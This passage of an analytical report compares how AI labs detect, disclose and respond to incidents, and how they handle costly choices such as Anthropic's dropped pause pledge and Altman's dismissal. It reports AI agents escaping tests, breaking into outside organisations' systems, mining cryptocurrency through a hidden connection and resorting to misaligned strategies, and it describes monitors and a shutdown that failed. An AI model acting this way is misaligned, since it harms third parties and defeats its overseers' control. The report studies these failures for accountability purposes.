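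Anthropic was under some pressure to disclose. Once it had told Irregular and the affected organisations, at least three other companies knew, and any of them could have talked. OpenAI's much larger incident had also made it easier that week to admit a smaller one. The October disclosures came after the Axios report, when journalists already knew that Anthropic was investigating. Still, reporters probably wouldn't have found the one false tip in a police spam folder on their own.

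Critics have a stronger case on detection. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and the false tip for ten weeks. Anthropic had also been slow to notice when Claude's answers got worse, but in that case customers were complaining. Here it had to rely on its own monitoring, which had missed every one of these incidents. The August post describes a related weakness in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated system's warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms, so some of those exercises stayed in use too long.

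Both readings are right, because they concern different stages of the response. Anthropic will probably disclose a serious incident once it has found one, even if nobody else knows, but it is much less certain that Anthropic will find the incident in time. Its new monitors can block a model's action before it happens. Anthropic says they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the hacking tests, but it designed them with those incidents in mind. A regulator should therefore ask Anthropic how many of its models' actions it monitors, and which kinds of harm it looks for.

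## Decisions that put money or control at stake

Most of the labs' incident responses required little sacrifice. Anthropic suffered some embarrassment and lost some working time by publishing the incidents in its hacking tests, and even OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were short. Four other decisions involved or risked far greater losses. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development, and in the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. In December 2026 news broke that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography.

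The two labs gave way when holding firm would have meant losing staff or their place in the AI race, while Anthropic held firm when doing so meant losing government business. The eight questions fit these decisions poorly because the decisions were deliberate choices, not accidents, so it is more useful to ask what each lab stood to lose under each option.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the company that sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quotes their explanation that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", for which they gave no examples.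 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and then moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023).

The directors had legal control of OpenAI, but other people controlled what it needed to survive:

- **Staff.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss him, signed it too. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. A planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it was unlikely to go ahead without him.
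- **Investors.** They pressed for Altman's return, and some explored suing the board, although they had invested on terms that put the mission ahead of their profits.
- **Microsoft.** It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to any employee who wanted to follow them. This made the staff's threat credible, because they could leave together and carry on with much the same work.

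By Monday the directors could refuse to reinstate Altman and keep control of a company with few employees, or reinstate him and show everyone that they couldn't dismiss him. They chose to reinstate him and announced a deal late on 21 November. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. In return, Altman gave up his own seat for the time being and accepted an investigation.

OpenAI (2023) announced that two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, would oversee the investigation and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), they attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace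 of development or finances. They found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) adds that the directors had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company, and had given Altman no chance to respond. Taylor said those directors had acted in good faith. Altman then rejoined the board.

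The lawyers seem to have had good access, but the public can't check their conclusions. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI published only a summary. The two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. In a podcast interview that May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the loss of trust was partly about safety, even if no particular product worried the directors.

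The board's silence was probably its most damaging mistake. It expected staff to accept the loss of a popular leader and a lot of money without giving them any evidence. Toner said the directors acted in secret because they feared Altman would undermine them if he found out. Secrecy prevented that, but it also meant they consulted almost nobody who could have told them how the staff would react.

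### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more dangerous. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause development or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its evidence to the British government.

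Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the promise with much narrower ones.

| Subject | 2023 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever its safety measures fall behind its models | Only if it has a clear lead, or if every rival with a comparable model has strong safety measures |
| Dangerous models at other companies | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and an independent trust approve |
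| Money | Anthropic will plan its finances to support a pause | No such promise |
| Openness | Share test results where possible | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The new conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. They don't cover the case where a pause would be most expensive, which is when a careless rival has a model as powerful as Anthropic's. Neither condition would be met in that case, and Anthropic could continue as long as it explained why.

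Anthropic had already weakened its position on risks from rivals before 2026. In a footnote to its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. By May 2025, another footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. To do so, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. In 2026 Anthropic made this exception the basis of the whole policy.

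Dropping the promise would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, but keeping it could have meant stopping development for an unknown period while OpenAI and Google carried on. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. It could have kept the promise in name by defining those safeguards loosely, but wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

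Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful lab could make the world less safe, because careless labs would then set the pace of development. Suppose, for illustration, that four labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 7.8% (1 − 0.98⁴). If one lab pauses and the others don't change, that drops to 5.9%. But if the other three become less careful without its influence, and their risk rises to 3% each, the total is 8.7%. So the argument works only if Anthropic's presence at the front makes its rivals noticeably safer. Anthropic does seem to have had some influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version of its safety policy. Nobody has measured whether those policies reduced the risk by enough for the argument to hold.

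Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it rejected this kind of reasoning. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went on, "has not yet arisen", so it changed the promise before having to pause to keep it. Anthropic did follow less expensive parts of the policy. In May 2025 it introduced the stronger safeguards that the policy required against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and it later described their cost as reasonable.

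Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what people thought it had promised. The policy had always allowed the board to amend it, and Anthropic followed that procedure. But thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Their complaint is reasonable, because a promise to stop gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it when stopping starts to look likely.

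Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy page in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and that summer it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. But pausing for a few weeks after an incident, when OpenAI had already announced its own pause, is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping while a rival overtakes.

### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center cited the February change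 and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic did weaken the policy, but not "quietly", since it published the new version with a long explanation and keeps the old ones online. The signatories make a stronger argument about branding. They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but argue that only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. If they are right, Anthropic benefited from the promise for more than two years without ever having to give up much to keep it.

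The signatories include safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and Gretchen Krueger, who, while at OpenAI, foresaw some of the harm ChatGPT did to vulnerable users. A few have commercial interests in AI, including Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who defended Grok in 2025 and now runs another AI company. Such a varied group is unlikely to share a motive. But agreement among people who dislike Anthropic for different reasons doesn't show that its policy is worse than OpenAI's.

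*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied to criticism by saying the company wants to show that it can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Anthropic still went public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It now has public shareholders who would lose money in a long pause, so choosing one would probably be harder than in 2023.

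### The Pentagon's terms

In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it risked a large part of its business to keep two other limits. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, under terms that did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials argued that the law already restrains the military and that a supplier should have no veto over operations.

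On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force Anthropic to cooperate. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

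Agreeing would have cost Anthropic no money, but the company would have given up two well-known limits and probably angered many of its staff. Even if the contract's full $200 million had arrived in one year, it would have been about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was then reporting. The label was a much bigger threat because many of Anthropic's business customers also work for the military. The company's finance chief later told a court that the label could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

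Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI could combine scattered records, each legal to obtain, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

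Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the label, finding that the government had probably retaliated illegally against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said the contract still barred using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, but the published wording relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI would also run the models only on cloud servers, with its own safety systems and staff involved. After criticism, it added a clearer ban on deliberately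 using its models to spy on Americans, and Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic.

OpenAI argued that technical controls protect people better than contract terms. This is plausible, because a supplier that can't see how the military uses its model can't enforce any terms. But limits that follow the law change with it, and Anthropic wanted limits that would still apply if the law or Pentagon policy changed. OpenAI's contract mostly did not provide such limits.

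Anthropic remained willing to work with the military despite its refusal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists it among the companies that once banned military uses and now seek defence partnerships. The refusal brought some rewards, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart that weekend. Nine months later, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. But Amodei couldn't have counted on any of this when he refused, so the decision is strong evidence that Anthropic will accept a large financial risk to keep at least some of its commitments.

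### The cryptography request

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets, and depends on mathematical problems too hard for anyone to solve in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and another federal office that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on those problems. The companies had not broken modern encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei writes that these private conversations began in the summer.

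The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The request came some weeks before December. VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

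If the labs paused, they would lose prestige and research time but not much revenue, since neither sells code-breaking. A pause might also delay the discovery of weaknesses that banks and governments need to fix. Continuing would leave more dangerous knowledge for a thief to steal and might provoke the government. Anthropic already knew how expensive it could be to refuse the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

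On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, though they may have agreed to one privately. The next day VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. By 7 December the NSA was considering tighter restrictions, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

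Anthropic published four cryptography papers on 30 November, probably after the NSA made its request. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the company may have finished the work earlier. According to Faisal's summary, the Financial Times reported that the labs' unpublished findings, not those papers, had alarmed the NSA.

The labs' earlier decision to tell the government is more informative, because they could have kept their progress to themselves, and reporting it gave officials a chance to interfere. They didn't tell the public for months, but that is easier to defend than OpenAI's silence about the German wiki, because announcing a weakness in encryption before anyone has fixed it helps attackers.

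### Why some commitments held

| Decision | What was at stake | Price of holding firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dismissal of Altman | The board's power over the chief executive | Most of the staff, and perhaps the company | The board gave way within five days |
| Anthropic's pause | A promise to stop if safety measures fell behind | Losing ground to rivals for an unknown time | Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to pause |
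| The Pentagon's terms | Two limits on military use | A contract and perhaps billions in revenue | Anthropic kept both limits |
| The NSA's request | No known promise, only a request | Prestige and research time | Unknown |

Legal structure explains little of this. OpenAI's directors had about as much formal power as a board can have, and they lost to employees and investors who had no vote. At Anthropic, the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's mission. Under the scaling policy, the board must consult the Trust about changes but doesn't need its consent, so the Trust could not have saved the promise to pause. Since April, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The 2026 policy also requires both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead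 rests largely on comparing its own risks with those of rivals' models. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. The law helped Anthropic more directly when a judge protected it from punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

Leadership can't be the whole explanation either, because Amodei led Anthropic both when it dropped one commitment and when it defended the others. Both decisions may come from his belief, shared by Anthropic's other leaders, that AI will be safer if careful companies stay at the front. Turning down the Pentagon risked money but let Anthropic keep competing, whereas a long pause would have prevented that. If so, outsiders should expect Anthropic to make expensive choices as long as they don't let its rivals overtake it.

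Outside pressure explains more, provided it includes pressure from employees. In 2023 almost everyone with power over OpenAI wanted Altman back. In 2026 the government punished Anthropic, while a court and many customers took its side. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics objected, but few of them could harm the company, and investors still bought $81 billion of its shares. A lab seems more likely to keep a commitment if somebody can penalize it for abandoning it. But pressure doesn't explain why Amodei initially refused the Pentagon, because he did so before he knew how much support he would get.

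Labs are likely to rewrite an expensive promise before they have to keep it, and outsiders can watch for this because the companies publish their policies. Anyone who compared Anthropic's footnotes about rivals could have predicted the change at least nine months ahead.

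## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they predict

A lab's record predicts some parts of its conduct much better than others. Labs usually confirm an incident within days once outsiders know about it, and they usually fix the specific fault. They are much less reliable at noticing incidents, acting on warnings and disclosing what nobody else has found. Expensive decisions are the best guide to how a lab will act in a crisis, but there have been too few to forecast this with confidence.

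### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the four costly decisions because the eight questions fit them poorly. It also leaves out the dismissals of October 2026 because OpenAI doesn't accept that they were a mistake. A question mark means the answer isn't public.

| Incident | 1. Who detected it? | 2. First signal to containment | 3. Did the lab stop it? | 4. Told those affected | 5. Told the public | 6. First account held? | 7. Outside review | 8. Repair held? |
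|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: theft, 2023 | ? | ? | ? | Staff, by April 2023 | No, the press did | Gave none | None known | ? |
| OpenAI: exit terms, 2024 | Staff and press | Over a year | After the press report | In about a week | Next day | In doubt | Complaint to the SEC | Yes, so far |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers, then users | 3 days from release | Released it despite doubts, then withdrew it | Within days | Within days | Mostly | None known | Partly |
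| OpenAI: mental health crises, 2025 | Users and families | About 5 months | Late | ? | After a lawsuit | ? | Tests of GPT-5 only | Partly |
| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge account | Lab | Banned one account, missed the next | Chose not to call police | After the shooting | No, the press did | Disputed | Contested in court | ? |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | About 55 days | Not in June; in July | Same day it found the link | Next day | Mostly | Six days on site, narrow scope | Partly |
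| OpenAI: German wiki, 2026 | Moderators | ? | ? | ? | No, others did | Gave none | None known | Partly |
| OpenAI: September escape, 2026 | Lab | 2.5 hours | Yes, after the automatic shutdown failed | ? | 5 days | Yes, so far | None known | Too early |
| Anthropic: Claude quality, 2025 | Users | About a month | Yes, once traced | From late August | Same time | Partly | None known | Specific fixes did |
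| Anthropic: Claude quality, 2026 | Users | About 5 weeks | Defended one change, then reversed it | Mostly on 23 April | Same time | No | None known | ? |
| Anthropic: two leaks, 2026 | Outsiders | A day or less | Yes | ? | Same day | Mostly | None known | A 2025 repair did not |
| Anthropic: hacking tests, 2026 | Lab, after OpenAI's news | Same day | Yes | From 3 days | A week | No | Broad access for METR | Too early |
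| Anthropic: false police tip, 2026 | Lab, ten weeks late | ? | Yes | 9 days | 11 days | Yes, so far | None known | Too early |
| xAI: Grok's text, 2025 | Mostly users | Under a day | Yes | Within 2 days | Within 2 days | Not in July | None known | One fault recurred |
| xAI: Grok's images, 2025–26 | Users and researchers | 16 days on X, longer in the app | Kept it for paying users at first | ? | Within days, as a warning | Disputed | Regulator's demands | Not fully |
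| Meta: hacking test, 2026 | Probably Irregular | ? | ? | ? | About a week | ? | None known | ? |
| Google: hacking tests, 2026 | Probably Irregular | ? | ? | Yes, date unknown | About 7 weeks, when the press asked | Yes, so far | None known | ? |

The lab clearly caught the problem first in only four of the 17 rows. Three of those four came after the Hugging Face attack, when labs began searching properly. Outside investigators are known to have worked from a lab's internal records in only two rows. Scope limited the Hugging Face review more than redactions did, because Greenblatt and the other reviewers said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in their report.

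### How each lab has changed

OpenAI has improved most at noticing and stopping escapes. Its willingness to volunteer bad news is harder to judge. It kept quiet about the theft in 2023 and the German wiki in 2026, then disclosed the September escape within five days. By then journalists, researchers and several governments were watching it closely, so one prompt disclosure isn't enough to show that its habits have changed.

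Anthropic became quicker to explain itself. In April 2026 it told customers about a bug 13 days after fixing it, and in July it disclosed its hacking incidents a week after finding them. But this may only mean that Anthropic treats safety incidents more seriously than product faults. Its detection hardly improved, since it missed the oldest hacking incident for about seven months.

xAI got worse. It stopped each of Grok's text failures within about a day, but left the image feature running for over two weeks, when the harm was greater and the feature was part of a paid product.

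### The same problem at four labs

In the summer of 2026, four labs learned that their models had entered other organisations' systems, so their responses can be compared more fairly. OpenAI told the public one day after it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic took a week. Meta took about as long, if it first heard about its incident from Irregular in late July. Google waited about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked, although its incidents were not trivial. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public repository at two others.

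OpenAI was both the fastest lab to disclose an incident and one of the slowest. Ortutay notes that its agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and that the Australian prime minister made this public on 24 September. OpenAI also kept the wiki incident quiet for weeks. The speed of its disclosures therefore varied about as much as it did across the four labs. That speed seems to depend on whether outsiders already had a clue that pointed to OpenAI.

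Anthropic is the main exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had broken into had noticed anything until that week. This is the best evidence that labs differ in candour, though it isn't conclusive.

OpenAI and Anthropic also made the same mistake in their first explanations. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had initially understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic had likewise blamed a faulty test before it blamed its models. The next time a lab blames the setup rather than the model, outsiders should treat that explanation as provisional.

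### Five abilities, judged separately

**Detection** is weak at every lab for which there is enough evidence to judge, and the problem isn't confined to American labs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes an Alibaba agent that, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and began mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it, not the researchers running the training. OpenAI likewise discovered what its agents were doing on 19 July through a cybersecurity alert about unusual use of credentials. Labs may be relying on security tools designed to stop human intruders.

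**Escalation** is harder to compare because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Its staff often got their warnings to people with authority, who then decided against acting. This happened with GPT-4o, the Tumbler Ridge account and the emails about security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had restarted the hacking tests, which included a version of that model. The upcoming launch may have influenced the restart, but no public evidence shows that it did. Anthropic's managers also accepted a known loss of quality in Claude Code, but too little is public about the company's internal warnings to say whether it responds to them better than OpenAI does.

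**Disclosure** is Anthropic's strongest area and OpenAI's most erratic. xAI was quick to explain Grok's text failures, but its explanations kept changing.

**Treatment of critics** can't be judged from written policies. By mid-2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy in full, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's record did not match its policy. They said the same of Google DeepMind and Meta, and criticised Meta most harshly because it was enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Anthropic has the best grade in this area, but it has not faced a public dispute like OpenAI's.

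At OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, narrow repairs like Anthropic's bug fixes and xAI's checks on unapproved edits mostly prevented the same fault from recurring, while broad promises to notice problems sooner or listen to staff were mostly not kept. The main exception is Anthropic's second leak of Claude Code, in which a narrow fault recurred.

### How much a good record is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose again that half of all labs are sound, and that when handling an incident well requires little sacrifice, sound labs do so 90% of the time and the others 70%. Incidents that require a large sacrifice separate the two groups better, because sound labs handle these well 70% of the time and the others only 20%.

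After four good responses to cheap incidents, the chance that a lab is sound is

0.9⁴ ÷ (0.9⁴ + 0.7⁴) ≈ 73%

After one good response to a costly incident, it is

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 78%

One test that requires a large sacrifice is therefore slightly more informative than four that require little. A bad response to such a test would lower the chance that a lab is sound in general to 27% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8)). A lab that passes one and fails another ends up at about 57%, close to where it started. Anthropic arguably did this in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped its promise to pause. Its choices that week are strong evidence of which sacrifices it will make, but much weaker evidence of whether it is sound in general.

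These calculations multiply the chances, which is valid only if each response is independent evidence. If the same few people handled all four incidents where responding well was easy, and did so in the same way, the four responses may be little stronger evidence than one, which alone would give 56%. If labs publicise only the incidents they handled well, outsiders will see four good responses whether or not a lab is sound, and their estimate should stay at 50%.

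The result for the costly incident assumes that unsound labs rarely do the right thing, which isn't true when they are forced to disclose. If 60% of unsound labs would have come forward in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face attack, its disclosure raises the chance that it is sound to only 54% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6)).

A lab with no bad responses on record could still fail often. If a lab fails 31% of the time, it still has about a 5% chance of responding well to eight incidents in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, eight good responses and no bad ones therefore rule out only failure rates above about 31%. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 good responses in a row, and no lab in the table has eight. The limit also applies only to incidents like the ones already observed.

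### Threats to the comparison

Some incidents are missing because nobody has found them or traced them to a lab. On 28 September, the evaluator Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had tried to hack its national archive in May and June. Ortutay reports that the attempts apparently failed and that Transluce could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, though the tactics were similar. An unattributed incident like this can't count against any lab's record.

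Labs that search harder for incidents find more of them, so they look worse. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Its review also covered "agent spam", its term for agents posting on other people's websites. A lab that counted only break-ins would report a lower total for the same behaviour. This probably makes Google, Meta and xAI look better by comparison, because they have not described searches as wide as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

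The companies are also changing. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and Igor Babuschkin, who explained one of Grok's failures to the public, now runs another company. OpenAI has dismissed METR's main contact there. Nearly all the evidence about Anthropic predates its stock market listing in November 2026. A listed company has to tell investors about serious problems, so Anthropic's future disclosures may come sooner but reveal less about its character.

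New laws will have a similar effect, since New York's 72-hour deadline will make some prompt reports compulsory from January 2027. Governments also influence decisions that look like a lab's own caution, so a delayed launch is evidence about a lab only if the lab could have gone ahead. Hiscott and colleagues note that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked it to. In June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

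The most serious threat is speed. OpenAI's timeline shows that its agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of servers by 12 July. OpenAI discovered the connection eight days later. By then, KQED reported, Hugging Face had shut the intrusion down on its own. In most of the good responses in the table, the lab corrected itself after outsiders complained. That works for a flattering chatbot, but not for damage that is complete before anyone complains. It also won't work for models that anyone can download, because no lab can switch them off. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people think these models are only three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

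### The AI Safety Index

An outsider could grade labs on their safety practices instead of studying incidents. The Future of Life Institute's Index does this for nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts read the evidence and graded the areas they knew best. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades. It set no fixed weights for the indicators, so an expert could decide that one serious failure mattered more than several good policies.

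The scores below come from the July 2025, December 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Lab | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |

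Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Anthropic's score changed by only 0.03 in a year when it both dropped its promise to pause and refused the Pentagon.

The Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, so those incidents provide a rough test of its ratings. Anthropic, ranked first, did disclose its incidents voluntarily. But Meta, with a D+ for information sharing, told the public much sooner than Google, which had a B-. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it tested its models so broadly, but one of those tests then led to the year's worst incident. The Index had measured how thoroughly OpenAI tested its models, not whether it could contain them during the tests. Its reviewers did note a related weakness, which was that some of OpenAI's outside testing finished only after staff had been using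 the models widely, leaving risks from internal use largely unexamined.

The most useful finding for a forecaster is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since endorsed slowing down in principle, but only if rivals in several countries stop too. Anthropic's decision in February therefore reflects industry-wide incentives more than anything peculiar to Anthropic.

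The Index relies mostly on public information, and the Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say or easily measure safety culture. It also can't always tell a bad practice from an undisclosed one. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. For the first time, xAI did not, which may explain part of its fall. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views could lower every company's grade without changing the ranking much. Mistral, the French lab ranked last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards.

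The Index is a reasonable guide to what policies labs have written and how openly they publish. Incidents are better evidence of whether labs follow those policies. A regulator should use both, and worry most when a lab has a good grade on a risk but has had a bad incident involving it.

### Conditional forecasts

These forecasts run to the end of 2027 and assume no major change in a lab's leadership.

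1. **If journalists or researchers are about to reveal an incident, the lab will usually confirm it within a few days.** This is the safest forecast and the least useful. Anthropic did so over its leaks, as did Google over Gemini. Several true reports that a lab denied, or ignored for more than two weeks, would refute it.

2. **If OpenAI finds another escape that outsiders haven't noticed, it will probably disclose it within a month until about mid-2027, and more slowly after that.** OpenAI was quick in September 2026, but earlier it had kept quiet, and research on drug companies suggests that the caution following a serious error fades. If OpenAI's disclosures in late 2027 are as prompt as in September 2026, the second half is wrong.

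3. **If Anthropic finds that its models have harmed an outside organisation, it will probably say so within two weeks, and its first explanation will be too kind to the models.** The evidence is its conduct between July and October 2026. The forecast fails if an outsider reveals an incident that Anthropic had known about for more than a month, or if its first explanations start to hold up.

4. **If a product update weakens a safeguard in Claude, users or outside researchers will probably notice before Anthropic does.** Users noticed first both times that Claude's answers got worse. The link from coding quality to safety is uncertain, so this forecast deserves only moderate confidence. One well-documented case of Anthropic catching such a fault first would weaken it, and two would be enough to drop it.

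5. **If Grok's next serious failure involves a feature that people pay for, xAI will take more than a week to stop it.** This rests on the image crisis alone. It would be wrong if xAI switched off a profitable feature within a day or two without an order from a regulator.

6. **If OpenAI's safety staff work with outsiders under unclear rules, the company will probably dismiss somebody else over it, and that person will be free to say so.** Two rounds of dismissals and the end of the old exit terms support this. Clear written rules followed by a year without such a dispute would suggest that OpenAI has fixed the problem. A former employee whom OpenAI punished for speaking would show that it had got worse.

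7. **If pausing would let a rival get months ahead, no leading lab will pause alone for three months or more.** The evidence is Anthropic's change of policy, similar retreats at three other labs and the conditions they now attach to any pause. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training for weeks in 2026, but both resumed before it cost them their position. A single voluntary pause of that length, while a comparable rival carried on, would refute this forecast.

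8. **If an escaped agent can do serious damage within an hour, the lab will probably not stop it in time.** OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, and no other lab has publicly shown that its own works against a real escape. OpenAI now says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Repeated success in unannounced drills, with outside assessors watching, would be good reason to abandon this forecast before a real emergency tests it.
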